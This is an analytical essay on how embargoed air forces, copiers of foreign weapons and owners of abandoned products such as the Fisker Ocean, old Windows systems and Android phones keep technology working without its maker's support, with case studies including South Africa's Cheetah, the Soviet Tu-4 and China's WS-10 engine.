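No unapproved part has been confirmed as a cause of any of the best-documented accidents. Investigators did not blame one for the crashes of Iran Air 277 or Iran Aseman 3704, and Russia's Western-built airliners appear to have had no fatal accidents since 2022. Too little is publicly known about the causes of Iran's seven accidental F-14 losses to rule an unapproved part in or out.

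This proves little, as a rough calculation shows. American aircraft of all kinds flew about 44 million hours a year around 1990, so the 14 accidents and incidents linked to bogus parts over nine years work out to one for every 28 million hours. Iranian airlines made perhaps 1.6 million flights between 2009 and 2018, or 2.4 million hours if each flight lasted an hour and a half. At the American rate, they would have had about a one in 12 chance of at least one such event. At ten times that rate, they would still have had a roughly 43 per cent chance of none.

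Unapproved and counterfeit parts are also harder to detect in an embargoed fleet. The Norwegian investigators recovered about 90 per cent of the Convair's wreckage and could compare its pins with the maker's specification. An investigator without the maker's drawings might see a broken pin and not know that it should have been twice as strong. An airline that had smuggled the part would also have good reason to keep quiet about it.

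### Why might warnings not reach these buyers?

After United's mechanic reported the soft spacer in 1991, Pratt & Whitney alerted its customers, who found 30 more. The AOG warning spread in a similar way. Aviation Week's *Industry Assessing Scope, Risk Of Unapproved CFM56, CF6 Parts Documentation* describes how CFM and General Electric notified regulators and updated their customers. The regulators then issued public notices.

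An embargoed airline could read those notices. EASA, the European Union's regulator, addressed its notice, *Aircraft Parts Distributed by AOG Technics*, to owners, operators, repair companies and distributors. Britain's regulator, the CAA, addressed its notice to organisations that maintain aircraft or manage their airworthiness. But the European notice listed the part names and numbers only as "multiple", so a reader had to know already whether AOG had supplied a given part.

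That is easy to check when the chain of invoices is accurate. But smugglers use front companies and vague customs descriptions to hide where a part is going, which can also hide where it came from. An embargoed airline might have an AOG part in an engine and see only the name of the last trader. It also could not openly ask Safran whether a certificate was real, as TAP did.

Warnings also depend on users reporting what they find. The FAA accepts anonymous reports of suspect parts, but its form asks for the name and address of the part's supplier. An embargoed airline that filled it in truthfully would tell the American government how it evades the sanctions.

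## Can an embargoed state replace the maker with its own industry?

An air force that makes its own parts does not have to rely on smuggled ones, whose paperwork may be false. Israel, South Africa and Iran all built aircraft industries for this reason and learned to repair and rebuild foreign fighters. None put a wholly new fighter design into service, and all kept importing parts, materials or expertise.

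### Salisbury's six responses

Salisbury (2023) sorts air forces' responses to an embargo into six types. He rates the skill each type requires only on a scale from basic to sophisticated, so the last column of the table describes what each involves in practice.

| Response | What the air force does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | Buys extra spares before the embargo | Foresight, money and good records |
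| Cannibalise | Strips older or damaged aircraft | Mechanics who know the type |
| Procure | Finds new sellers of parts or aircraft, or hires foreign technicians | Buyers with contacts, and crews who can learn a new type |
| Maintain | Makes its own spare parts | Drawings or samples, the right materials, precise machining and testing |
| Replicate | Builds or rebuilds aircraft to a foreign design | A production line and engineers who understand the design |
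| Innovate | Designs and builds a new aircraft | Design teams, test facilities and a source of engines |

Salisbury calls the first three dependency and the last three self-sufficiency, but describes the line between them as blurred. A state that makes its own spares or aircraft usually still imports some of the components, metals or machine tools. Even Russia, which has built its own jets since the 1940s, relies on foreign parts. In 2017 a Russian report on a planned helicopter radio jammer found that domestic manufacturers could replicate only 242 of the 921 foreign components it required.

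### Rhodesia

Rhodesia's white minority government declared independence from Britain in 1965 and came under a United Nations embargo the next year. Its aircraft were mostly British, and some of their engines were in Britain for maintenance when the embargo began. A history that Salisbury quotes gives Rhodesian engineers most of the credit for keeping the Canberra bombers flying. The air force reportedly relied on South African companies for the hardest maintenance.

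Rhodesia never built an aircraft industry. It looked for Hunter fighter engines on the black market and smuggled in whole aircraft, some of them in crates. By one of the more cautious estimates, its air force grew from 71 aircraft to 132. Many of the additions were light civilian aircraft, which were good enough because the guerrillas it was fighting could not challenge it in the air.

### South Africa's spare parts

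South Africa had more warning. The United Nations first urged countries to stop selling it arms in 1963 and made the embargo compulsory in 1977. According to the CIA's *South Africa* (1990), the government began preparing a decade before the embargo became compulsory, mainly by buying licences to make foreign weapons. Its last big purchase, a $480 million package that included French Mirage fighters for local assembly, was complete by 1977. The agency estimated that these stocks gave South Africa 10 to 15 years to develop replacements.

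Nearly 105,000 people worked in South African weapons production in 1982, about 7 per cent of the manufacturing workforce, according to press figures in the CIA's *South Africa* (1983). Armscor, the state arms company, had about 6,000 trainees and apprentices.

Accounts differ on how much this reduced the air force's dependence on foreign parts. Salisbury repeats a claim that by 1979 South Africa made every spare for its French helicopters. According to FlightGlobal, the embargo pushed Atlas, Armscor's aircraft company, towards almost total independence. But in 1983 the CIA found that South Africa still depended on foreign suppliers for components and spares for nearly all its aircraft, which casts doubt on the claim about helicopters. France had stopped selling South Africa fighters and helicopters in 1978 but kept honouring contracts for spares.

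Later research is closer to the CIA's view. *South Africa's Defence Industry* (Botha, 2003) concluded that local industry could meet most of the armed forces' needs but had to import modern combat aircraft and many ordinary electronic components. *Embargo Disimplemented* (Landgren, 1989) traced the industry's technology to France, West Germany, Israel, Italy, Britain and the United States.

### The Cheetah

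South Africa's best-known aircraft of the embargo years was the Cheetah, which Atlas began producing in 1986. Atlas fitted old Mirage III fighters with new wings, new electronics and canards, which are small extra wings near the nose. The defence minister called it "our very own fighter". Israel supplied technology and support, though Salisbury found that sources disagree about which country did the work, or how the two divided it.

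The Cheetah kept a French-designed engine, which was its main weakness. The CIA's *South Africa's Defense Industry* (1989) gives figures that work out to at most 0.53 pounds of thrust for each pound of aircraft. The Soviet-built MiG-23s that Cuban pilots flew in Angola had 0.79. The South African air force therefore kept its Cheetahs out of the fighting there.

According to the same paper, Armscor could not yet build jet engines. Ten months later, the CIA's 1990 paper reported that Atlas was making the Mirage's Atar 9K50 engine on its own. The later paper drew on newer information and is probably right about the Atar, but the engine was a 1960s design that Atlas had first assembled under licence. Salisbury writes that South Africa also had to import the titanium for its engines.

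Building a modern fighter was a much bigger task. Quwa (2019), a defence news site, reports that Carver, the planned all-South African fighter, would have needed more than 4,000 engineers at its peak. Atlas had about 6,100 staff of all kinds in the late 1980s, and reportedly a tenth of them were foreigners.

The government cancelled Carver in 1991 because it was expensive and the threats it was meant to counter had faded, according to Engineering News' *South Africa's fighter programmes have developed the local aerospace sector*. The air force eventually replaced the Cheetah with the Swedish Gripen. Since peace removed much of the reason for Carver, its cancellation does not prove that South Africa could never have built it.

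### Israel after the French embargo

Israel lost its main supplier of fighters when France imposed an embargo after the 1967 war. By then, Israeli workshops had been repairing aircraft for 14 years and building a French jet trainer under licence for seven, according to Mangasarian's 1992 doctoral thesis, *Independence or Dependence?*. Israel formed the first squadron of its Nesher fighter, a version of the French Mirage 5, in 1972.

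Sources disagree on how much Dassault, the Mirage's maker, helped Israel build the Nesher. Mangasarian writes that Israel Aircraft Industries, the state manufacturer, acquired the plans illegally. Smithsonian magazine's *The Lion That Never Roared* says the company used licensed Dassault blueprints, tools and jigs (frames that hold parts in position during assembly). If the magazine is right, Israel still had much of the maker's support when it built the Nesher.

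Israel escaped its dependence on France largely by coming to depend on the United States. Its next fighter, the Kfir, reached the air force in 1975. It combined the Mirage design with an American engine, which Israel built under licence with 40 per cent of the parts imported. That gave the United States a veto over exports of the Kfir, which it used.

Israel then tried to design a fighter from scratch. Ovadia Harari, who led the early design team, told Smithsonian magazine that when work began in 1974, "We didn't have the knowledge." The work eventually led to the Lavi, which was to have an American engine, wings and tail. The United States spent more than $1.5 billion on it. Prototypes flew, but Israel cancelled the project in 1987 because of its cost. By then the air force already had modern American fighters, the F-15 and F-16.

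### Iran's foreign technicians and first parts

Iran began from a weaker position, because about 95 per cent of its aircraft were American and it had relied on Americans to maintain them. In 1984 about 120 foreign technicians were working there, fewer than a sixth of the number of Grumman engineers who had left. The technicians included Filipinos, South Koreans and people from at least one West European country, according to the CIA.

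Swiss and Filipino technicians also helped Iran Aircraft Industries, the state repair company, with its largely unsuccessful attempt to make F-4 engine parts. Engine parts are a difficult product to start with because they must withstand extreme heat and stress as well as fit.

Buying parts was often easier than making them. Iran ordered many by contacting companies listed in *Interavia*, a Swiss defence magazine. It also got some F-4 parts from Israel, and investigators found Israeli components in an F-4 whose pilot had defected to Saudi Arabia. Iran sometimes did without parts and equipment it could not buy or make. The electronic warfare equipment on its F-4s was in such poor repair that headquarters ordered crews to remove it.

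In 1991, more than a decade after the cut-off, Iraq sent many of its aircraft to Iran for safekeeping. Iran was unfamiliar with them, and reportedly still hired foreign engineers, from the Soviet Union, North Korea and Pakistan, to maintain them.

### Iran's claims of self-sufficiency

In 1994 the head of Iran's air force claimed that the force had become self-sufficient "in all fields", including repairs and parts manufacturing. American experts disagreed. Salisbury takes a middle position, reasoning that Iran must have made some parts itself to keep so many old aircraft airworthy.

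In 2019, 25 years after Iran declared itself self-sufficient, the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged that the most capable aircraft in the Iranian air force were still American ones from the 1960s and 1970s. This casts doubt on Iran's claim, though lack of money may be part of the reason it had not built anything better.

Iran learned to take grounded aircraft apart and restore them. In late 2015 it announced that technicians had spent 80,000 hours returning three aircraft to service, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2015). One was an F-14 that had not flown for 14 years, and the others were a Chinese-built fighter and a Swiss trainer. Two years earlier, Iran had reported spending 45,000 hours on two Mirage F1s from Iraq.

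At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 13 years of one person's work for each aircraft in the first group and 11 for each Mirage. The work could still be worthwhile for a country that cannot buy replacements. StrategyPage doubted that the Mirages were fit to fight, and reported that Iran got parts from smugglers as well as local workshops, with help from Russia and China. The site is openly scornful of Iran's air force and mistakes the propeller-driven Swiss trainer for a jet, so its opinions should be treated with some caution. The working hours, however, are Iran's own figures.

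### The Kowsar and the An-140

In November 2018, Iran announced mass production of a fighter called the Kowsar and declared it "100-percent indigenously made", but Salisbury describes it as an overhaul of Iran's old American F-5s. If so, it would be like the Cheetah, another overhauled foreign fighter that South African leaders had presented as their own.

A factory that builds new fighters can replace Iran's losses, but one that converts existing F-5s doesn't enlarge the fleet and can work only until it has converted them all. StrategyPage put the number of F-5s in service at about 40 in 2015, fewer than half of them flyable.

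Iran assembled the An-140, a small turboprop airliner, from Ukrainian kits at a factory near Isfahan, with the consent of the plane's maker, Antonov. Iranian workers gained experience of building an airliner, but Iran still relied on Ukraine for the design, the kits and the engines.

One of these Iranian-assembled aircraft, a Sepahan Airlines An-140, crashed just after takeoff from Tehran in August 2014. Iranian investigators concluded that one engine shut down as the aircraft was leaving the ground, at the same time as the engine's electronic control had a fault. They also found that the aircraft was too heavy for the conditions, partly because the flight manual was unclear. Since the engines and the design were Ukrainian, the crash is weak evidence that Iran assembled the aircraft badly.

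### What the more successful programmes had in common

The table compares how far each state got with fighters. The times start from the French embargo of 1967 for Israel, the compulsory United Nations embargo of 1977 for South Africa, and the American cut-off of 1979 for Iran.

| State | Experience before the cut-off | Most advanced fighter programme completed | Time taken | Continuing imports |
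|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodesia | Repairs | None | – | Aircraft, engines, heavy maintenance |
| Israel | Repairs and licensed production | Kfir | 8 years | American engine parts and electronics |
| South Africa | Repairs and licensed production | Cheetah | 9 years | Electronics, titanium, foreign engineers |
| Iran | Repairs, with much American help | Kowsar | 39 years | Spare parts |

The two quicker states had built foreign aircraft under licence before they lost their supplier, so their engineers had already worked with a maker's drawings, tools and methods. Iran had to train many of its people during a war, after the Americans had left.

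Israel and South Africa also had foreign help and plenty of money. The CIA found that weapons made in South Africa cost more than imports, partly because the country's small forces needed only short production runs. In 1987 a senior Armscor official said that South Africa could obtain any military technology it needed, though usually at a premium and in US dollars. Even so, Mangasarian concluded that at the end of the Cold War, Israel and South Africa were still importing most of the kinds of major weapons they had imported 30 years earlier.

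All four states could also get around their embargoes. Salisbury found that no embargo has ever blocked all supplies, so none of these cases shows how an aircraft industry would do without any outside supply. Four cases are also too few to separate the effect of early training from the effects of money or foreign help.

### Do these cases leave out the failures?

Historians may write more about the states that adapted, because those states left aircraft and factories to study. If so, these cases make replacing the maker look easier than it is.

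The objection is partly right, because Salisbury chose his cases to illustrate his framework. His notes list other embargoed states that he did not study in detail, such as Ethiopia in the 1920s and North Korea. He also rates Iraq, under embargo from 1990 to 2004, at the same medium technical level as South Africa and Iran, but gives no example of Iraq making its own parts or aircraft. In 2009, Iraq was still trying to recover 19 MiG fighters from Serbia.

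But the studied cases include failures. Rhodesia built no industry, Iran's first engine parts mostly failed, and Israel and South Africa gave up on a new fighter. Because of how they were selected, these cases can't be used to estimate how often embargoed states succeed. The selection also weakens, to a lesser degree, the argument about what success requires, since some states that failed may also have had trained engineers, money and foreign help.

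Salisbury's few details about North Korea suggest that a fuller sample would look worse. The country's air force still flies aircraft types that entered service between 1949 and 1959, and American intelligence estimates that its pilots fly 15 to 25 hours a year because of fuel shortages and the difficulty of keeping aircraft working. In 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean ship carrying MiG-21 engines and fuselages from Cuba.

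## How reliable are copies made by reverse engineering?

Israel and South Africa built foreign-designed fighter aircraft with the help of licences, drawings or foreign advisers. An operator with none of these can still try reverse engineering, which means working out how to make something by studying an example of it.

The reliability of copies varies widely. The Soviet Union copied an American bomber and an American missile in about two years each, and both copies stayed in service for many years. China's first modern fighter engine, which drew heavily on a Russian one, reportedly lasted only 30 hours in 2010 and took roughly another decade to become dependable. Hardly anyone has published failure rates for copies, so most of the evidence concerns early faults, engine life and whether the copier kept buying the original.

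### What can a copier learn from a turbine blade?

The first turbine blades in a jet engine sit just behind the combustion chamber, where the gas can reach about 1,370°C. That is close to or above the melting point of the nickel alloys used for blades, so makers cast the blades hollow to let cooler air flow through them. The blades also spin so fast that the force slowly stretches the hot metal, an effect called creep.

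Suppose an engineer has one good blade and no drawings. A scanner will measure its outer shape, and X-rays will show the air passages. Chemical analysis will identify the alloy, and a microscope will show how its crystals are arranged.

Tolerances are harder to find. If a blade's wall is 1.03 mm thick, the drawing might allow anything from 0.95 to 1.05 mm, or only 1.02 to 1.04 mm. Measuring 50 blades would show how much the factory's output varied, but not how much variation the engine could tolerate. According to Andrea and Mauro Gilli's *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), a difference of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can matter in a modern jet engine.

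Heat treatment is similarly hard to copy. Makers heat and cool a blade in stages to grow tiny particles that strengthen the alloy. A microscope shows the particles but not the temperatures and times that produced them, and in a used blade the engine's heat has already changed the particles. The pins in the Partnair crash were soft even though they had the right size and composition.

A finished turbine blade has passed the maker's tests, so a copier can't learn from it which flaws the maker would have rejected. Nor can the copier learn from it why the blade was designed that way. A cooling hole may sit at an odd angle because an earlier version cracked there, or because the angle suited an old drilling machine. A copier who can't tell which has to reproduce every oddity or risk removing one that matters.

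Small errors can be costly. Engineers often estimate creep life with the Larson–Miller formula:

T × (20 + log₁₀ t) = constant

Here T is the metal's temperature in kelvins and t is the number of hours it lasts under a given load. Suppose the original blade lasts 1,000 hours at 1,000°C, or 1,273 kelvins. If the copy's cooling passages are slightly too narrow and it runs 20 degrees hotter, it will last about 440 hours. The copy would still fit the engine and could pass a short test run.

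Some of what the copier lacks is tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and cannot fully write down. An engineer with 30 years in manufacturing may know that one design will be easier to make than another without being able to explain why. Gilli and Gilli point out that very advanced companies have sometimes failed to reproduce an innovation even with the original blueprints. (A thief of AI model weights avoids this problem, because a copied file is identical to the original.)

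### The Soviet Tu-4

During the Second World War, the United States refused to supply the Soviet Union with B-29s, the most advanced American bombers. In 1944 several B-29s got into trouble on missions against Japan and diverted to Soviet territory. The Soviets kept three flyable aircraft and the wreck of a fourth.

In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 within two years. Tupolev's team took one aircraft apart, kept another for reference and flew the third. They analysed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 drawings, with help from more than 900 factories and institutes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*. American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially hard to analyse, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009).

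Stalin demanded an exact copy because changing one part could force changes in others. This is a sensible rule for a copier who does not know the reasons for a design. The team even reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage, although Leonid Kerber, who worked on the project, later explained that they copied such details to protect themselves from the secret police. They did make substitutions where Soviet industry could not match the original or had something suitable already:

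| Part | B-29 | Tu-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium skin | 1.59 mm (1/16 inch) as standard | 0.8 to 1.8 mm, because Soviet mills worked in metric sizes |
| Engines | Wright R-3350 | Soviet ASh-73TK, descended from older Wright engines built under licence |
| Guns | .50-calibre machine guns | 23 mm cannon |
| Tyres | American | American, bought abroad as war surplus |

Engineers had to check the strength of each aluminium part before choosing a thickness. Even so, the Tu-4 weighed only about 1 per cent more than the B-29. The team also copied the B-29's remote-controlled gun system, which Western observers had thought Soviet industry could not build.

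The Tu-4 first flew on May 19, 1947, 23 months after Stalin's order. Its engines overheated, its propellers ran out of control and its de-icing failed. During one engine fire, nine of the 11 crew members parachuted from the plane before the fire went out and the pilot landed safely.

Bad copying explains only some of these faults. Early B-29s also had overheating engines, and the Tu-4's engine was a Soviet design. The landing gear is a better example of a copying problem, because the team struggled to reproduce its mechanism and the gear kept failing in service.

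Engineers eventually corrected the faults. By 1950 the Soviet air force had nine regiments with 32 Tu-4s each, and factories had built 847 when production ended in 1952. The Soviets began replacing the Tu-4 in 1954 because jets had made it obsolete. China fitted some of its Tu-4s with new engines and flew its last one until 1988.

The Tu-4 was therefore good enough for regular service, but without an accident rate we cannot tell whether it was as reliable as the B-29. Copying the B-29 took up much of the industry of a very large country, so few embargoed states could do the same.

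### The K-13 missile

The American Sidewinder, a short-range missile that steers towards the heat of an aircraft's engine, was easier for the Soviet Union to copy. In September 1958 a Taiwanese fighter fired a Sidewinder that lodged in a Chinese MiG-17 without exploding. The MiG's pilot landed with the missile still inside, and China later gave the Soviet Union a captured Sidewinder.

The K-13, the Soviet copy of the Sidewinder, entered limited service in 1960. Its parts were so close to the original's that Western examiners could swap them between captured K-13s and Sidewinders, and both missiles still worked. One book claims that a Swedish spy also supplied the plans, but Soviet accounts mention only the Sidewinder that came from China. If the book is right, the K-13 is weaker evidence of what a copier can learn from the object alone.

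The K-13 was simple enough for other countries to make. Romania and India built it under licence, and China successfully tested its own version in 1967. But export versions had wiring faults, and both missiles on an Indian MiG-21 once failed to fire at a Pakistani fighter. India replaced its K-13s with French missiles by the mid-1970s, while other countries kept theirs for decades. The Soviet Union also produced several improved models, so its engineers had learned enough to change the design as well as copy it.

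A missile also operates for less than a minute, while the parts of a copied jet engine have to survive hundreds of hours of heat and vibration.

### China's J-11B and its engine

China first assembled the Russian Su-27 fighter under licence. It cancelled the contract in 2004, after about 100 aircraft, and in 2007 revealed the J-11B, which had a nearly identical airframe. The National Interest's magazine article *China Stole This Fighter From Russia* reports that 90 per cent of the J-11B's components were Chinese-made. Chinese workers had already assembled the original many times, so they knew far more about it than someone who had only a captured example.

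China had much more trouble with the engine. Its WS-10 copied a lot of technology from the Su-27's AL-31 engine, according to StrategyPage, and first appeared in J-11s in 2004. Five years later the head of AVIC, the state aircraft company, called the engine's quality unsatisfactory.

Press reports from 2010 said that the WS-10A, an early version of the Chinese engine, lasted 30 hours, while the AL-31 needed refurbishing after 400. StrategyPage gives 900 hours for the AL-31 as Russia delivered it. The figures may not all measure engine life the same way, and 30 hours is so low that it may describe one bad batch. Even by the lower figure, the AL-31 lasted about 13 times as long as the WS-10A.

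China's purchases also suggest that its engine was not ready. In 2010 it announced that the WS-10A was replacing the Russian AL-31 in its J-10 fighter, and soon afterwards it ordered another 123 Russian engines. Russia could not make AL-31s fast enough to meet China's demand, so some Chinese fighters probably got WS-10s before the air force was fully happy with them.

A Chinese military workshop reportedly found a way to extend the life of the Russian AL-31 engine from 900 hours to 1,500. So China could improve a good engine while it was still struggling to build one of its own.

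The WS-10 later improved. In 2011 AVIC began a drive to improve quality control across its factories. By November 2021, 17 years after the first WS-10s appeared in J-11s, the WS-10C was reliable and in mass production, according to StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2021). The same article judged the WS-10C inferior to the F119, the engine of the American F-22 stealth fighter.

### The J-15 and Iran's Phoenix copy

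China's J-15, a carrier-based fighter, combines the J-11B with what engineers learned from a prototype of the Su-33, the naval version of the Su-27. China reportedly bought the prototype from Ukraine, which had kept it after the Soviet Union broke up. Engineers can learn from a prototype how the wings fold and how the landing gear absorbs the shock of a carrier landing, but it lacks the corrections the maker made later for production aircraft.

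The J-15 entered service in 2012 with Russian engines, and observers first saw one with a Chinese WS-10 in November 2022. The timing suggests that China was slow to trust the WS-10 over the sea but now does, though China also had a separate reason to switch, which was to stop depending on Russia.

Iran had genuine Phoenix missiles to study and crews who had fired them in combat. Its own version, the Fakour-90, looks much like the Phoenix and reportedly uses technology from the Hawk missiles that Iran had earlier adapted for its F-14s. But a long-range missile depends on its radar, its electronics and a battery that still works after years in storage, all of which are harder to copy than its shape. No independent results from test firings appear to be public, so the Fakour-90's reliability is unknown.

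### Does complexity make imitation harder?

Gilli and Gilli argue that rising complexity has made advanced weapons much harder to copy than they were a century ago. Many scholars had assumed the opposite, because a latecomer can skip the innovator's research costs and mistakes.

In their view, copying is a shortcut only if the copier can develop or buy the necessary factories, laboratories and skills fairly easily, and if the innovator's know-how spreads quickly. Both conditions held around 1900, when a great power mainly needed money and large factories. Japan's navy still relied mostly on British-built warships in 1905, but by 1913 Japan had commissioned two battleships larger and faster than their British counterparts.

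The number of components in a combat aircraft rose from hundreds in the 1930s to about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each new part can interfere with others. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 to 5.6 million in the F-35. Factories must also be more precise, because three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's ability to avoid radar.

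Stolen information may be of little use without the right tools. Soviet spies learned how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The tools can sometimes be acquired later, as when the Soviet Union bought better machines from the Japanese company Toshiba.

Even a rich country with the maker's help can struggle to adapt an existing design. Japan worked with the United States to develop the F-2 from the American F-16. According to a scholar whom Gilli and Gilli quote, the F-2 was no better than a standard F-16 and cost at least twice as much to build.

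The Tu-4 doesn't fit this argument well, because the Soviets copied the B-29 in two years even though it had about 105,000 parts. Part counts are hard to compare, since they may or may not include rivets. But the Tu-4 suggests that the number of parts matters less than whether the copier can make the most difficult ones or find substitutes. Tupolev had a suitable engine available, whereas China had to learn to make one.

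### China's aircraft since 2019

Robert Farley, an American political scientist, objected that China might trail the United States in stealth but led everyone else, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). Michael Horowitz, another critic, had earlier warned that weapons would become easier to copy as they used more civilian technology. He and Shahryar Pasandideh debated this with the Gillis in *Correspondence* (2019). CNAS (2019), a Washington research organisation, thought China might match American military technology even though the Soviet Union never had.

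China's later progress supports Farley. In September 2025 its navy showed the J-35, China's second type of stealth fighter, taking off from an aircraft carrier by catapult. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) found that most of the Chinese military's current capabilities came from absorbing foreign technology, but also that advanced technologies were hard to copy.

The Spectator's *The frightening advance of China’s military capabilities*, an opinion piece, cites the air fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 as a sign that China has caught up with the West or passed it. Pakistan said that its Chinese-built J-10C fighters had shot down several Indian aircraft, including French-built Rafales. India admitted losses but did not say how many. The fighting was a serious test of Chinese missiles and radars, but it was too short to show how long the engines last. The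 J-10C is also not a copy of an American fighter, so its success does not show that copying one is easy.

Engines remain the best test of how reliable copies are, because making them depends so heavily on tacit knowledge. According to *China thrusts forward on military aero-engine development* (Narayanan, 2024), the gap between Chinese and foreign military engines had started to narrow by July 2024, but China still relied heavily on Russian ones. The blog Alpha Defense, a weak source, reports that China now produces the WS-15, an engine with as much thrust for its weight as the American F119. Even if that is true, thrust can be measured in a short test and doesn't show how long an engine lasts. No figures for the WS-15's life between overhauls appear to be public.

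The Gillis were probably right that stolen designs would not let China skip the slow work of learning to make things. Their forecast that China would not catch up "any time soon" looks more doubtful, because China did much of that work anyway. It had money, a huge industry and two decades in which it could keep buying Russian engines while its own engines were failing. Iran had none of these advantages when it tried to make engine parts for its F-4s in the early 1980s.

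## When do users keep abandoned technology working without its maker?

Owners of a car or phone that its maker has abandoned cannot spend two decades learning to build an engine, as China did. But they can organise openly and share what they learn, unlike an embargoed state or a pirate.

Outsiders have successfully kept some products working without the maker's support. Volunteers have helped keep thousands of Fisker electric cars on the road since the company went bankrupt in 2024, and outsiders write security fixes for old computers and phones. Such efforts have worked badly where a repair needs the maker's code or permission, or where a mistake could kill someone.

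### The Fisker Ocean

Fisker, an American company, had made about 11,000 of its Ocean electric SUVs when it filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. It sold about 3,300 cars from its inventory to American Lease, a New York company that leases cars to ride-hailing drivers, according to Davis Polk's *Fisker confirms and consummates chapter 11 plan*. That left at most about 7,700 with other owners. The Fisker Owners Association grew to 4,000 members, according to Electrek's *Fisker went bankrupt and owners built open source car company*, so perhaps half of those owners joined.

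Parts were the easier problem because Magna Steyr, an Austrian contract manufacturer, had built the car for Fisker, and both Magna and several parts suppliers are still in business. The association bought parts in bulk, which cut the price of a key fob from about $1,000 to a fraction of that. It also helped set up supply through specialist dealers and persuaded several insurers to keep covering the car. In Europe, skilled members travel to repair other members' cars. The association also expected American Lease's fleet to create a market large enough for companies to keep making parts.

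Keeping the software working was harder. A Fisker service employee told Electrify News, in *The Real Cost of Fisker's Bankruptcy*, that before the bankruptcy the company could repair cars remotely 90 per cent of the time. In October 2024 American Lease agreed to pay an extra $2.5 million and to run Fisker's cloud servers for five years, for private owners as well as its own fleet. According to *Fisker Ocean EVs Will Remain Cloud-Connected After All* (Dnistran, 2024), the association said it would also get the car's core software and diagnostic tools.

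The association never got a signed agreement with American Lease, according to Electrek. American Lease later asked it to pay 58 per cent of the running costs but refused to provide itemised invoices, and the two sides fell out. Private owners lost their remote connection, and the dispute blocked a software recall.

Members had meanwhile worked out how to read the car's internal networks and fault codes. One wrote a program that does what Fisker's phone app does, but it relies on the company's cloud servers, so it cannot replace them. No outsider has taken over the code that controls safety-critical systems, much of which Magna and other suppliers wrote.

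### Recalls without a manufacturer

The Ocean had five American safety recalls, two for parts and three for software. Fisker repeatedly changed its mind about whether owners should pay for the labour. The US Justice Department objected that the law requires the manufacturer to pay for everything, and the final bankruptcy plan made Fisker do so, according to InsideEVs' *Fisker Ocean Recall Costs Will Be Covered By The Automaker, Judge Rules*. The association took part in the negotiations, but the government had the legal power to insist that Fisker pay. Fisker's notice to owners said they could enrol for repairs and refunds until June 30, 2026.

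Two of the recall letters show why money alone was not enough. One concerned door handles that could stick and trap people inside. Fisker planned to test each handle with a tool from the supplier and replace any that failed. An independent workshop could do the same if it had the tool and new handles. The other letter concerned a fault that could shut down an electric motor while the car was moving. Fisker planned to send out software that changed the limits at which a safety monitor cuts the power. An owner who guessed at those limits might stop the unwanted shutdowns but also disable the protection against a real fault.

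### The Ocean in 2026

Many Fisker Ocean cars still work, and parts supply is now good, according to the Fisker Owners Association's *Buying a Fisker Ocean in 2026* (2026). The association offers an update that makes key fobs more reliable. *Fisker Went Out Of Business Before Giving The Ocean Hands-Free Driving* (Tsui, 2026) reports that an outside company, Comma AI, is adding the hands-free driving that Fisker never delivered.

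According to the same guide, some cars have stopped working for good and windscreens are scarce. Insurers have written off cars after minor accidents. The association blames limited parts and specialised labour, but the car's low value must also contribute, since insurers usually write off a car when repairs cost too much relative to its price. The Ocean has lost over 75 per cent of its value in three years (Brownell, 2026, *Here's How Much A 2023 Fisker Ocean Has Deprecated In Three Years*).

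It is unclear how many private owners get full software updates. Carscoops' *Fisker Owners In Sweden Are Finally Getting A Payout After Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that the car still receives periodic updates because American Lease bought the codebase. This seems to conflict with Electrek's account of the broken deal, unless the updates go mainly to American Lease's own fleet or owners get them another way.

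Nobody seems to have published how often Oceans break down or how many no longer run. The association has reasons to sound hopeful, because it sells memberships and its members own the cars. However, it is frank about the drawbacks in its guide.

### Windows patches from outside Microsoft

Fisker owners had little success with the car's core software, but outsiders do repair Windows without Microsoft's source code, the human-readable version of a program. The Slovenian company ACROS Security sells one such repair service, 0patch, and has promised to provide it for Windows 10 until at least October 2030, five years after Microsoft ended regular free support.

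Its engineers study the compiled program, find the instructions that cause a flaw and write a few replacements. A small program on the customer's computer inserts these into memory while the faulty program is running. The file on the disk stays as Microsoft issued it, so its digital signature remains valid.

In November 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Equation Editor, an old part of Office. ACROS, a security company, compared the two versions and concluded that someone had edited the compiled program by hand, perhaps because Microsoft no longer had usable source code. Two months later Microsoft removed Equation Editor because of another flaw. ACROS then patched that flaw and told customers how to restore the program.

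But ACROS depends on Microsoft more than this suggests. It can use Microsoft's patches for newer versions of Windows to find the same flaws in an old one, as an attacker can. ACROS fixes only the flaws it considers most dangerous. Its method suits small corrections but would be a poor way to redesign a badly planned part of the system.

### Volunteer Android for old phones

Volunteers can do more for an abandoned phone, because Google publishes most of Android's source code. The largest volunteer version, LineageOS, brings newer Android releases to phones whose makers have stopped updating them. LineageOS continues an earlier project, CyanogenMod, whose servers were shut down in December 2016 by the company behind it. The volunteers could legally copy the code and carry on, but they needed a new name because the company owned the old one.

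A phone also contains firmware, the low-level software that runs parts such as the modem. Manufacturers usually supply it only in compiled form and sign it with a secret key, and the phone will not run firmware without a valid signature. A phone running LineageOS can therefore have this month's Android fixes while its modem still has years-old flaws.

The manufacturer also decides whether an owner can install another operating system. On many phones, the owner can switch off the check on the main operating system, but on some they cannot. Volunteers may be unable to install even a complete, working update on a locked phone.

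The table sorts the faults in these cases by what an outsider needs to repair them.

| Fault | Can outsiders fix it? | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty door handle on an Ocean | Yes | A better handle and a competent workshop |
| Small flaw in a Windows program | Often | The compiled program and a skilled engineer |
| Flaw in Android's open code | Yes, if the phone can be unlocked | Public source code |
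| Flaw in a phone's modem | Rarely | The maker's source code and signing key |
| Wrong limits in the Ocean's motor software | Probably not safely | The supplier's code, test data and a way to install the update |

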